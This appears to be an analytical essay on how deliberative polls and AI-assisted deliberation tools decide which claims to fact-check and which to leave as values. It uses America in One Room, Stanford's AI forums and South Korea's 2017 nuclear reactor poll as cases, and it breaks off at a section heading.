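# Drawing the fact-value line in deliberative polling and AI-assisted deliberation tools

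## How deliberative polls and AI tools separate facts from values

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read a briefing on an issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and organisers have since run it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. More recently, developers have built AI tools for tasks such as drafting statements that a divided group can accept, supplying participants with information, or gathering the public's views on how an AI system should behave. Whoever runs such a poll or tool has to decide which statements to treat as facts that organisers may supply or correct, and which to leave to the participants as questions of value.

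Many statements mix facts and values. One example is "this reactor is safe", a claim that mattered in 2017, when South Korea's government consulted the public on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. Part of the claim can be calculated. Engineers estimate how often a reactor of a given design would have an accident that damages its core by working through the ways equipment can fail and fires can start. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Status Report* (2020) lists the designer's figures for the APR1400, a Korean design whose reference plant is Shin Kori 3, as less than one such accident in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and less than one large release of radioactivity in 1,000,000. Over the 60 years the designer expects a reactor to run, the first figure implies at most about a 1 in 1,700 chance of core damage.

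Deciding whether the reactor is safe also requires a judgment about how low these numbers must be. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists the different answers national regulators have given. The American and Japanese regulators set an objective of one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Korea's regulator sets the same objective for existing plants but 1 in 100,000 for new ones, the Dutch regulator sets a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, and the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. A reactor with a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 would meet the American objective by a factor of ten but exceed the Dutch limit by the same factor. The comparison is rough, since some of the numbers are limits and others targets, and countries differ in which hazards they count.

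The United States also has a goal that refers to deaths. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted goals for an "acceptably low level of risk" to the public. One of them, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*, is that nearby residents' risk of fatal cancer from a normally operating plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes. Experts can work out whether a plant meets that figure. Choosing 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01% means deciding how much risk a plant's neighbours should have to bear.

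The example illustrates three kinds of statement. A *factual claim* is a statement that a process treats as true or false on evidence, and therefore open to checking or correction, such as the claim that the core-damage frequency is below 1 in 100,000. A *value judgment* is a statement about what is good, right or more important, which a process leaves to the participants, such as the view that Koreans should accept the remaining risk in return for the electricity. A *value-laden factual claim*, such as "This reactor is safe," can be checked, but its wording, threshold or selection depends on a judgment about what matters. These definitions depend on how a process treats a statement, so the same sentence may fall into different categories in two polls.

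### The steps of a deliberative poll

*Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the design of a deliberative poll. The organisers first interview a random sample of the population, drawn so that every citizen has an equal chance of selection. This survey records people's opinions before they have had any special reason to study the issue. Not everyone interviewed agrees to deliberate, so the organisers compare those who attend with those who don't. Fishkin and Luskin report that participants are generally older, better educated and more interested in the topic, though not by much.

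Those who accept then receive the briefing, which is written or filmed and usually gives background facts together with arguments for and against each option. An advisory board of experts and interested parties checks it beforehand for balance and accuracy. Accuracy is judged statement by statement, while balance requires the briefing as a whole to include each side's main arguments and answers to them. Within the arguments, Fishkin and Luskin also distinguish "empirical premises", which they call relatively debatable, from purely factual information, which is not open to debate. For example, a reactor's capacity of 1,400 megawatts would be factual information, and the claim that closing it would raise electricity bills would be an empirical premise. The board can simply correct an error about the capacity, but for the claim about bills it may have to make sure that the opposing view appears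 too. It has to judge which treatment a given statement needs.

The participants next gather in one place, typically for a weekend, and alternate between small groups and plenary sessions. Random assignment to the groups means that people talk to others quite unlike themselves. Trained moderators keep the discussion civil, encourage the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure the group discusses every major argument in the briefing. They add no knowledge of their own, so if a participant says something false in a small group, the correction has to come from another participant, the briefing or, later, an expert.

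In the plenary sessions, experts with competing views answer questions that the small groups have prepared, and nobody rules on which expert is right. The questions concern what a policy would cost, what it would lead to and what people would have to give up for it. Fishkin and Luskin stress that these are not simple questions of fact with indisputable answers. Because experts disagree on them, the panel has to represent a balanced set of perspectives.

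At the end of the weekend, the participants answer the original questions again. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe a version with questionnaires at the first interview, on arrival and at the close. The difference between the first interview and the close estimates the effect of the whole experience, including the weeks before the event, when people who know they will take part read and talk more at home. The difference between arrival and close estimates the effect of the weekend alone. Many polls also have a control group, a separate random sample that answers the questions without deliberating. If opinion in the control group shifts as much, the cause is more likely to be something in the news than the deliberation.

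The surveys often contain knowledge questions, which have answers that the organisers count as correct. Fishkin and Luskin report that average knowledge gains of around 10% are very common and that some are far larger. In a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share of participants who knew how the proposal would let the prime minister remove the president rose from 16% to 73%. The participants who ended up knowing the most also accounted for a disproportionate part of the net change in opinion, which Fishkin and Luskin take as a sign that information drives the change. That interpretation assumes that the organisers asked about the facts that matter to the decision. The details of a constitutional procedure may matter a great deal to one voter but very little to another who objects to monarchy as such.

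### What people would think under good conditions

In *Why deliberative polling?*, a 2017 Korea JoongAng Daily article addressed to South Koreans, Fishkin explained the purpose of deliberative polls. He argued that ordinary polls mostly pick up impressions of headlines. One vote among millions changes nothing, so it is rational for most people to spend their time on their jobs and families instead of on the arguments about nuclear power. Some of the opinions in ordinary polls may not exist at all. For example, many Americans gave pollsters their view of the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law that the pollsters had made up. He also objected that open meetings and online forums attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings. A deliberative poll is meant to show what citizens would think if they had "good conditions for thinking about the issue".

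A deliberative poll tries to estimate an *idealised opinion*, meaning what people would think if they were better informed and had reflected more. No one can observe this for a whole country, so the answers a few hundred people give in the final survey stand in for it. They can do so only if the sample resembles the country and the conditions for deliberation were good. If the briefing were misleading, the survey would record what people think after being misled. The method's credibility therefore depends on the people who vet the facts.

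The article calls for an advisory group to vet the briefing for balance and accuracy. It also says that technocrats should not decide the fate of the reactors by themselves, because the decision raises questions of value and in a democracy experts "should not just apply their own" values. Together, these demands suggest that experts should be responsible for the facts and citizens should supply the values. This works well for a reactor's capacity in megawatts. But to confirm or correct the statement that the reactor is safe, an advisory group would first have to adopt somebody's safety threshold, and the Dutch and American thresholds give different results.

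### Three ways a factual claim can carry values

Values affect more than the threshold for "safe." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* covers three lines of argument that apply to briefings as much as to science, though philosophers still dispute the scope of each.

Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. Philosophers call the concepts behind them "thick", and the encyclopedia cites Hilary Putnam's argument that such concepts entangle fact with value. Its example is "dangerous technology", a phrase used both to describe what the technology may do and to judge it. "Safe" works the same way. An advisory board can ask the writers to replace "safe" with a frequency per reactor-year, but this removes what most readers wanted to know along with much of the evaluation. Technical terms don't always solve the problem either. Gordon and colleagues found that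 some countries define a "large" release of radioactivity by a quantity of caesium-137, while others define it as one that would force people to move away for a long time.

Values also affect how much evidence a person demands before asserting something. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no hypothesis is ever certain, so whoever accepts one has to weigh how bad it would be to be wrong. Some patients die of side effects if scientists wrongly declare a drug safe, and others die without treatment if scientists wrongly declare it unsafe. A board faces a similar choice when it decides how a briefing should present the reactor's risk. Ten reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year, would run for 10,000 years on average between accidents, so nobody can confirm the figure by counting accidents and everyone has to rely on models. Stating the number without qualification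 may falsely reassure people, but qualifying it heavily may frighten them away from a good source of power.

Finally, someone has to choose which true facts to include. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, points out that most truths interest no one (the encyclopedia's example is the number of offside positions in a low-level football competition) and that people select the significant ones according to their goals. The writers of a briefing on nuclear power could give the risk of core damage as 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year or as 1 in 1,700 over the life of a reactor. They could include or leave out waste storage and the deaths from burning coal. Every sentence might be accurate in each version, so checking statements one by one would reveal nothing wrong. Only a check for balance could reveal a problem, and that requires a view of which arguments are the main ones. Fishkin and Luskin's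 standard is that every point of view held by a significant part of the population should receive attention. This standard depends on how popular a view is, so it can conflict with accuracy when a widely held view rests on a mistake.

### Five rules for deciding what to check

Organisers and designers have handled these difficulties with five rules. In the classic deliberative poll, a board vets everything in the briefing before the participants see it. The strength of this rule is that people with opposed interests sit on the board and can object to each other's wording. But the board cannot vet what participants and experts will say during the weekend.

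Another rule is to check only some kinds of claim. Organisers might verify statistics, for example, and let the opposing sides argue over predictions. This spares them from ruling on many value-laden claims, but they still have to decide what kind of claim each statement is.

Organisers can also check claims on request. The Living Voters Guide, a website that the University of Washington created in 2010, let Washington State residents post arguments for and against ballot measures, and in 2012 Seattle Public Library librarians served as its fact-checkers, as American Libraries reported. The aim was to bring accurate information into public discussion without confrontation, according to *Integrating On-demand Fact-checking with Public Dialogue*, Sukrit V's summary of a 2014 paper by Kriplean and colleagues about the service. Because users decide which claims to have checked, a false claim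 that nobody doubts goes uncorrected.

Some designers don't check participants' factual claims at all. The main example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. An AI mediator is a language-model system that uses group members' written opinions to draft statements the group can accept. The Habermas Machine generates many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them and returns the winner of a simulated election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of information and gave priority to aggregating opinions fairly. Without fact-checking, no one has to draw a line between facts and values, but a false belief that most members share can pass into the group's statement.

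Facts and values can be hard to separate even when organisers ask only about values. Collective alignment means using public input to decide how an AI system should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers in "value-sensitive domains". OpenAI compared their rankings with those a model derived from the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. The two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracies. How bluntly a chatbot should criticise a conspiracy theory is a question of value, but calling a theory pseudoscience makes a factual claim about it.

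The remaining rule is to let a language model choose which facts to give people and how to present them. Tessler and colleagues describe two forms of such an "expert on tap". The model may draw on balanced information that people have vetted beforehand, which keeps much of the advisory board's role, or it may search the web, which leaves the selection of facts to the model. They note that in both forms the model has to pick the most relevant facts from a vast body of knowledge and present them neutrally.

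In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested how talking an issue over with a chatbot affects people's opinions. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six models and one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. Three quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest, the control group, chatted about travel. On average, opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, a pattern that did not appear in the control group. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues call the overall influence broadly desirable for what people know and believe, but acknowledge that chatbots may change minds by quite different means. Their benchmark compares shifts in opinion,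 so a chatbot could score well while getting particular facts wrong, and any slant in the original briefings would become part of the standard.

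## America in One Room and Stanford's polls about AI: briefings vetted by an advisory board

America in One Room was a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy (now the Deliberative Democracy Lab) organised the event with By the People Productions and Helena, a non-partisan organisation.

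NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and a control group from its national panel. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), 2,741 people in the group meant for deliberation completed the first questionnaire. The organisers drew the 526 participants from those willing to come, and 523 of them completed the final survey. In the control group, 1,101 people answered the first questionnaire and 844 answered the second. According to Participedia, both groups received the briefing, but the organisers' own journal article, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021), states that the control group did not.

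### Who wrote and vetted the briefing

The briefing was 60 pages long, according to Helena's *America in One Room*, and covered 47 policy proposals that presidential candidates or other policymakers were promoting at the time. According to the executive summary, the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, policy experts from both parties and an advisory board "prepared and vetted" the briefing. That wording leaves open whether different people wrote and checked a given passage.

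The summary also doesn't describe a procedure for settling objections, and the procedure affects which facts end up in the booklet. If any board member can veto a sentence, the booklet will lose facts that one side finds awkward. If the majority decides, it can overrule a minority that is right. The board can also print both versions, but readers may then think a well-established fact is in dispute.

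The Deliberative Democracy Lab says the briefings contain background analysis and competing arguments for and against the proposals. Another deliberative poll from 2019, on immigration in Houston, put the two in separate packets. The University of Houston's *Immigration Policy Options* contains the arguments on each option and refers readers to a background packet with a glossary. Separating them helps readers, but it also marks the background as settled. Moderators take their groups through the arguments on each side, so a slanted sentence there will probably draw a reply, while the same sentence in the background may go unchallenged.

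Fishkin and colleagues explain that the America in One Room briefing deliberately did not link proposals to candidates or parties, so that participants could consider them on the merits. For example, it covered "baby bonds", a government-funded savings bond for every newborn, without mentioning that they were a centrepiece of Senator Cory Booker's campaign. Many voters use a party's support as a clue to what a policy would do and whom it would help. The organisers judged that this clue would hinder thinking more than it would help. That judgment is reasonable, but it is about which true facts are good for people to have, so checking the briefing for accuracy could not have settled it.

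The limited time made the booklet more important. Each issue got a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute plenary session. The immigration briefing contained nine proposals, according to Siu's *Deliberative Polling on Immigration*, so a small group that covered them all had about ten minutes for each.

Balance also depended on the experts. Siu lists three on the immigration panel: Theresa Cardinal Brown of the Bipartisan Policy Center, Tim Kane of the Hoover Institution and Frank Sharry of America's Voice. America's Voice campaigns for legal status for undocumented immigrants, and Kane, though from a conservative institution, later wrote a book arguing that immigration makes America stronger. None of the three came from a group that campaigns for less immigration, so the panel may have been balanced between left and right without being balanced on immigration. The experts may still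 have presented the case for restriction fairly, and the briefing included arguments for it.

Small groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers, who replied during the event. Participants could therefore settle a factual dispute that neither the briefing nor the panel had covered, if someone in the group thought to ask.

### Sorting the parts of one proposal

One health proposal was that people "should be automatically enrolled in a more generous version of Medicare", the federal insurance programme that mainly serves Americans aged 65 and over. The questionnaire also asked participants whether they agreed that providing such care for everyone "will require increasing the debt to impossible levels". Participedia reproduces both wordings. The two sentences contain or assume several kinds of claim.

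| Claim | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare mainly serves people aged 65 and over | Fact | The law and enrolment records |
| Covering everyone would cost the government a certain amount | Forecast | Estimates, which depend on assumptions about prices and use of care |
| The programme "will require" more debt | Causal claim | Whether taxes or savings elsewhere could pay for it |
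| The debt would reach "impossible levels" | Value-laden factual claim | A forecast of the debt, plus a judgment about how much is too much |
| Everyone should be enrolled | Value judgment | The participants |

The statement about debt would be hard for a board to correct. Economists could estimate the programme's cost, but Congress would decide how much of it to borrow, and no economist can establish the point at which a debt becomes impossible. The organisers treated the statement as a matter of opinion and asked participants to rate their agreement from 0 to 10. Average agreement rose from 5.5 to 5.9, particularly among Democrats. Over the same weekend, support for the proposal fell from 48% to 40%. Participedia suggests that growing concern about cost may explain the fall, in which case a claim that nobody could prove or disprove helped to change the result.

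Facts also appeared inside the proposals. The proposal to repeal the estate tax stated that the tax applied to individuals worth at least $11 million and couples worth at least $22 million, but not that the top rate was 40%. Defenders of the tax would want voters to know the thresholds, and opponents would want them to know the rate. The proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership described it as a trade agreement "excluding China", which is true but can lead readers to think of it as a way of competing with China. These wordings could affect the level of support in both surveys, but they cannot by themselves explain why people changed their minds, since participants saw the same text before and after deliberating.

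### What the knowledge questions measured

The questionnaire included seven knowledge questions. The Center for Deliberative Democracy reports that the organisers chose them from the topics discussed, including the number of undocumented immigrants, the countries in the Paris climate agreement, the Affordable Care Act, the capital gains tax rate and trade agreements. Participants' average share of correct answers rose from 46% to 60%, or about one more question out of seven. The control group's average rose by one percentage point, so the news can't account for much of the participants' increase.

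Most of these topics have an answer that anyone can look up. The number of undocumented immigrants is harder, because nobody counts them directly and the organisers have to decide which estimates to accept as correct. But a range of a few million is easier to defend than a judgement on whether Medicare for everyone would cause unbearable debt. The organisers' rule seems to have been to score what can be looked up and record beliefs about consequences as opinions.

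This rule keeps disputed forecasts out of the score, but it also excludes many of the claims a decision depends on. Someone could learn the capital gains tax rate without learning anything about whether a higher rate would reduce investment. The score also can't reveal gaps in the briefing. If the organisers draw their questions from what participants read and discussed, the test is unlikely to include a fact that the briefing left out.

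### How opinion changed in each party

Fishkin and colleagues classified 26 of the 47 proposals as cases of extreme polarisation. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the 0-to-10 scale, and most of those in each party who took a position had to be on the same side as their party's extreme. After deliberation, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant, including one where the parties ended up on the same side. The control group changed very little. The table gives some of the larger shifts.

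| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 58% to 75% against | 65% to 34% in favour |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 63% to 78% against | 79% to 40% in favour |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children | 89% to 95% in favour | 36% to 61% in favour |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 66% to 88% in favour | 23% to 62% in favour |
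| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 76% to 80% against | 69% to 48% in favour |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 82% to 59% in favour | 63% to 71% against |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | 70% to 56% in favour | 63% to 66% against |
| Fund a bond for each newborn | 62% to 21% in favour | 15% to 5% in favour |

A narrower gap between the parties doesn't prove that the briefing was balanced, because a booklet slanted towards the Democratic position on refugees would also have moved Republicans towards Democrats. Both parties became more opposed to reducing refugee numbers, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that opinion shifted markedly towards sympathy for immigrants and refugees, though they say "every effort was made" to provide balance. They mention that many participants had undocumented relatives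 or acquaintances, whose perspectives became part of the discussion.

The results on the economy are evidence against a simple partisan slant. The largest shifts were among Democrats, who turned against expensive proposals from their own side after hearing concerns about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs. If the organisers had favoured one party on other topics, they would have had to favour the other party on this one. The results cannot rule that out, and a later section covers studies of which way opinion moves across many polls.

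### The 2021 poll on climate and energy

Two years later the organisers repeated the exercise on a single subject, climate and energy. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page for the 2021 event reports a national sample of 962 people and a control group of similar size. The participants met online in 104 small groups, moderated by software rather than people. Their materials included a briefing document, four short videos and a demonstration of En-ROADS, a simulator that calculates how climate and energy policies would affect global temperature. The Lab lists a steering committee and expert advisers, some of whom also sat on the panels. Its partners included California Forward and the Greater Houston Partnership, a business group from a city with a large oil industry.

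The Stanford Woods Institute, an environmental research centre, published the organisers' written answers to audience questions from a webinar on the results. One person asked why so many participants had changed their minds. The organisers replied that people had generally learned more about climate change, and noted that more participants, especially Republicans, had come to believe that humans cause it. They counted agreement with this claim as learning, whereas in 2019 they had treated agreement about the cost of Medicare as opinion. The evidence justifies the difference, since the human cause of recent warming is well established. But it means that the organisers did not decide what counts as a fact by how much the public disagreed. Many Americans doubted the human cause, so a rule that gave every popular view equal standing would have presented it as an open question.

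A larger choice in the poll's framing was to start from the goal of Net Zero, the point at which humanity no longer adds to the total of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Participants discussed options for reaching it and could oppose any of them. When someone in the webinar asked whether participants had considered how much they would pay to reach Net Zero, the organisers said that they had discussed cost to some extent but had not deliberated about willingness to pay. The questionnaire had an item on this, and the answers hardly changed. How much to give up for a cleaner energy supply is a question of value that a deliberative poll is well suited to explore. Participants missed the chance to discuss it, however accurate the briefing was.

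Participants' opinions moved on the questions they discussed. Support for carbon capture and storage rose from 49% to 64% overall and from 29% to 53% among Republicans. The parties remained divided on measures that would affect people more directly, such as ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, which 71% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans supported.

### Can participants tell whether a briefing is balanced?

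Several people at the Stanford Woods Institute webinar worried about bias. When asked how they ensured that the materials and the experts' answers were fair, the organisers said that they had worked hard to vet the material with diverse experts and that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants". They then gave these figures, among others.

| Statement in the 2021 evaluation | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
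|---|---|---|---|---|
| The briefing materials were valuable in clarifying my positions | 83% | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| The plenary sessions were valuable in clarifying my positions | 77% | 87% | 73% | 67% |
| The platform tried to make sure that opposing arguments were considered | 70% | 75% | 67% | 66% |

In 2019 the ratings had been higher still, with 90% calling the briefing valuable and 90% the plenary sessions.

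These figures are weak evidence of balance. The first two statements are about usefulness, and a one-sided briefing can be very useful to someone trying to settle on a position. The third is closer to a question about balance, but it concerns the discussion software, not the booklet. A better question is whether the briefing, the plenary sessions and the small groups were balanced. The organisers said in another answer that they had also asked this directly and had published the results elsewhere. Agreement across parties would show that readers did not find the booklet slanted, which is worth knowing because partisans are usually quick to detect hostility to their own side. The 20-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the value of the plenary sessions might reflect such a reaction, or Republicans might have found the subject less rewarding.

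Even a direct question can miss omissions, because participants cannot notice the absence of a fact they have never heard. Suppose the health care section had compared what countries spend but left out how long patients wait for surgery. A reader who already followed the subject might object, but most readers would not, and the briefing is meant for people who have not followed it. Participants can therefore give high ratings to a briefing that omits an important fact, particularly one that neither party's experts had an interest in raising.

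Other tests could find such gaps. Before the event, organisers could ask experts on each side who didn't work on the briefing to list the most important facts missing from it, and publish the lists with the board's replies. They could also give some randomly chosen groups a version with a disputed fact added. If final opinions differed between the two versions, including that fact would have mattered, whatever participants thought of the booklet. The experiment would cost more and require larger samples, but it would test the selection of facts directly.

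### The organisers' claim about reasoning for accuracy

The organisers also reply with a point about how people process information. Psychologists call thinking that serves a goal "motivated reasoning". Fishkin and colleagues draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who in 1990 distinguished reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours from reasoning that aims at accuracy. Kunda concluded that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to be evaluated, to justify their judgments or to make them public, and when their judgment will affect somebody's life.

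Fishkin and colleagues argue that a deliberative poll creates these motives because participants have to give reasons to people who disagree with them, believe that their views will matter, and work together on questions for the experts. If partisans had previously heard only their own side, an honest attempt to get things right should bring them closer together. The researchers expected this even among people who began at the extremes, and participants who had started at 0 or 10 did move closer together on all 26 polarised proposals.

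The results are consistent with the argument but don't establish it. They measure what people concluded, and several things could produce the same change, including liking for members of the other party, which also rose. The design also leaves out one of Kunda's conditions, because participants never have to defend their final answers in public. They give those answers in confidential questionnaires, and moderators never call for a show of hands, which protects participants from pressure to conform.

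Careful reasoning also depends on having the right material. Wanting to be accurate should help participants notice a weak argument or ask for a missing figure, and may even lead someone to contribute a fact from experience that the briefing lacks. But if the briefing is incomplete, careful readers can all reach the same mistaken view, and hold it more confidently than careless readers would.

Fishkin and colleagues also offer evidence that reading matters less than critics suppose. When researchers tested the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Reading a slanted booklet is therefore unlikely to persuade people by itself. The booklet could still influence them, though, because it also sets the agenda for the discussions, which do change opinions.

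Someone at the webinar raised a different objection, that polarisation comes mainly from values rather than facts. According to the Stanford Woods Institute document, the organisers answered that participants bring their values to the discussion and weigh trade-offs among them, "but in a context that is also evidence-based about the facts". Separating values from facts in this way is sensible where the evidence is clear, as it is on the cause of global warming. The statement about Medicare and "impossible" debt is harder to classify as fact or value, because the participants had to supply part of the standard for judging it.

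### Polls sponsored by technology companies

Stanford's lab has also run deliberative polls with technology companies, including several with Meta under the name Community Forum. In the first, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality. In the second, in October 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. In the third, in October 2024, participants from countries including India, Nigeria and Turkey discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a purchase. Several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal, backed a 2025 forum on AI agents.

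A company that sponsors a poll about its own products has an interest in the answers. Outside reviewers can strike out false or flattering statements, but vetting does less about the choice of topic. A forum on how chatbots should behave starts from the assumption that companies will offer them, much as the 2021 climate poll started from Net Zero. Participants who want to keep chatbots out of some part of life need a proposal that lets them say so.

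Facts about AI are also harder for a board to vet than facts about taxes or refugees, for two reasons. Companies often know more than anyone else about how their systems fail, so reviewers may depend on the sponsor for the figures they are supposed to check. The figures also go out of date quickly. A sentence about what chatbots could not do might have been accurate in the 2023 briefing and false by the 2025 forum. A board can require a date and a source for each such claim, but it must still let participants decide whether, say, one mistaken purchase in a thousand is acceptable for an agent that spends their money.

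## South Korea's 2017 nuclear poll: a dispute over which claims needed checking

In 2017, South Korea's government held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, on the south-east coast. President Moon Jae-in had promised during the election campaign to cancel them, but when he took office in May, the work was 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, according to Participedia. Critics objected to wasting that money, and people near the site expected jobs and other benefits from the project. In June, Moon said he would follow a public consensus instead. Construction stopped while a committee organised the poll.

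The committee had nine members and about three months. To keep it neutral, the government let supporters and opponents of the reactors strike names from the list of candidates, and it appointed no energy specialists. Joo, Lee and Park report in *A Study on Developing Public Deliberation Committees* (2019) that the pro-construction side immediately complained about the lack of specialists. The committee was acceptable to both camps but couldn't judge a dispute about reactor design on its own.

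The committee surveyed 20,006 people by telephone and drew 500 from those willing to take part, balancing them by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 478 attended an orientation on 16 September and 471 completed the final weekend, from 13 to 15 October. In between, they studied a sourcebook and 11 video lectures, five from each side and one from the committee.

### Who wrote the sourcebook and who checked it

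The sourcebook, the poll's briefing, had 70 pages and four chapters. The committee wrote the first, which explained the poll, and the second, on nuclear power and its history in Korea. Each camp wrote a chapter making its own case. The printers reversed the order of these two chapters in a random half of the copies so that neither camp always came first.

The Korea Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, and the Korean Nuclear Society, an association of nuclear scientists and engineers, represented the pro-construction side. Their opponents were a coalition of civic and environmental groups called Citizens' Action to Scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Each side had its own chapter and could present its case as strongly as it liked, but nobody had to make the facts in the two chapters agree.

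Participedia reports that a panel of experts confirmed all the numerical claims and that nobody reviewed the other arguments. Joo and colleagues, who draw on the committee's own white paper, describe a narrower check in which the experts looked only at the data each side cited and its sources, because the coalition had refused to let them check its arguments. The committee chose ten experts from the nominees of three science and engineering bodies.

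The difference between the two descriptions matters because a figure can match its source and still not support the sentence it appears in. An expert who checks only the match has no reason to object to that sentence.

The coalition may have distrusted the experts. In July, the Korea Federation for Environmental Movements had criticised the government for letting academic societies with conservative, pro-industry leanings nominate the committee's members, and similar bodies nominated the fact-checkers.

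### From a request for fact-checkers to a threat to withdraw

The pro-construction side had wanted more checking from the start. On 3 August, in *A Fact-Check Committee Should Be Formed* (2017), the Korean Nuclear Society called for a separate body to rule on both sides' claims, and argued that the exercise's success depended on the quality of the fact-checking. It listed questions that were confusing the public, including whether giving up nuclear power would raise electricity prices, how much spare generating capacity the country needed, how many jobs renewable energy would create, and what nuclear and solar power would cost in future.

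The society called for a ruling on all of these, but most are forecasts, which rest on assumptions about fuel, technology and policy. The right amount of spare capacity also depends on how much people will pay to avoid blackouts.

The committee asked the two camps to check each other's drafts instead of creating such a body. The experts would then review the drafts. If the camps could not agree about a claim, the other side's view would appear in a footnote.

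The two sides first had to agree on the chapter headings, which took weeks. The pro-construction side proposed five questions centred on nuclear power, beginning with whether it was economical, while the coalition wanted to start from energy policy in Korea and the world. The anti-nuclear campaigner Lee Heon-seok, whom Joo and colleagues quote, later explained that each side hoped to avoid a topic it found awkward. For the coalition this was the money already spent on the reactors, and for its opponents it was responsibility to future generations. The committee wanted a point-by-point comparison, so it pressed both sides to use the same headings.

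*From the Suspension of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 to the Decision to Resume* (2017), a chronology written from the pro-construction side, dates the events that followed. On 8 September, the two camps agreed that the committee would settle the headings and that neither camp would rewrite its chapter wholesale. Two days later, the coalition submitted a version with more than 40% of the text changed. When the committee refused it, the coalition suspended its participation and threatened to withdraw from the poll. It complained that the headings favoured the other side and that the committee was stopping it from revising its own chapter.

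The pro-construction delegation replied on 15 September with *Citizens' Action Should Respect the Citizens' Panel* (2017). It defended the rule that unresolved claims should be labelled as one side's view, adding that "claims and facts are different". Its stronger objection was that both camps had spent about two weeks checking the drafts, and a late rewrite made much of that work useless.

The committee conceded most points because a poll that one camp had abandoned would not have settled anything. The pro-construction side accepted the new chapter on 21 September, saying it did so for the sake of the process. By then the participants had attended the orientation without a sourcebook. They received it on 28 September and had about two weeks to read it, instead of the usual four.

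### Who could speak as an expert

On 20 September, during this quarrel, the committee asked two ministries to stop state-funded research institutes and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the reactors, from helping the pro-construction side. The coalition had demanded this on the grounds that public bodies should stay neutral. The request caused another quarrel.

In *Guarantee the Right to Know* (2017), the pro-construction delegation answered that almost all of the Korean nuclear industry consists of public companies and state-funded institutes. It argued that without their staff, nobody could give the participants specialist information. The delegation threatened to cancel or postpone several public debates, and one regional debate went ahead without it. On 2 October the committee reversed its position. It found no law against institute researchers giving their opinions,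 and decided that experts should take part as fully as possible.

Both camps had a point. People who know a reactor well have usually worked for an organisation that benefits from building it, so excluding everyone with an interest would also have excluded much of the knowledge. But including them left the camps unequal. A verification committee that separately reviewed the whole poll compared the speakers at the final weekend. The pro-construction side's ten speakers were nearly all nuclear specialists, three of them from the state company. Only six of the coalition's 12 were academics, and the others included campaigners and a local resident. According to Joo and colleagues, the committee called the failure to correct this imbalance a serious error.

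### Nineteen objections

The Korean Nuclear Society published *Regret over Deliberation Materials That Broke with Principle and Fairness* (2017) on the day the sourcebook came out. The society said that the pro-construction side had raised 19 objections to the coalition's chapter, and that the coalition had adopted 2, added footnotes for 5 and left unchanged 12 passages the society considered false. It also said that its own side had accepted all of the coalition's comments or allowed footnotes to them.

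Because the society was a party to the dispute, its count is better evidence of what it objected to than of how many errors the chapter contained. It gave reasons for 15 of its objections, so those can be judged one by one. In some cases it had found an error, but in others it wanted to remove a statement without denying that it was true.

One mistake was arithmetical. The coalition wrote that if the land needed for solar power shrank "5% at a time" over the next five years, the total would fall by about 30% by 2030. The society pointed out that a fall of 5% every five years gives about 13%. Even 5% a year for five years gives only 23%. The experts who checked the data and sources had not corrected this.

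#### New nuclear capacity: 27 or 54 gigawatts

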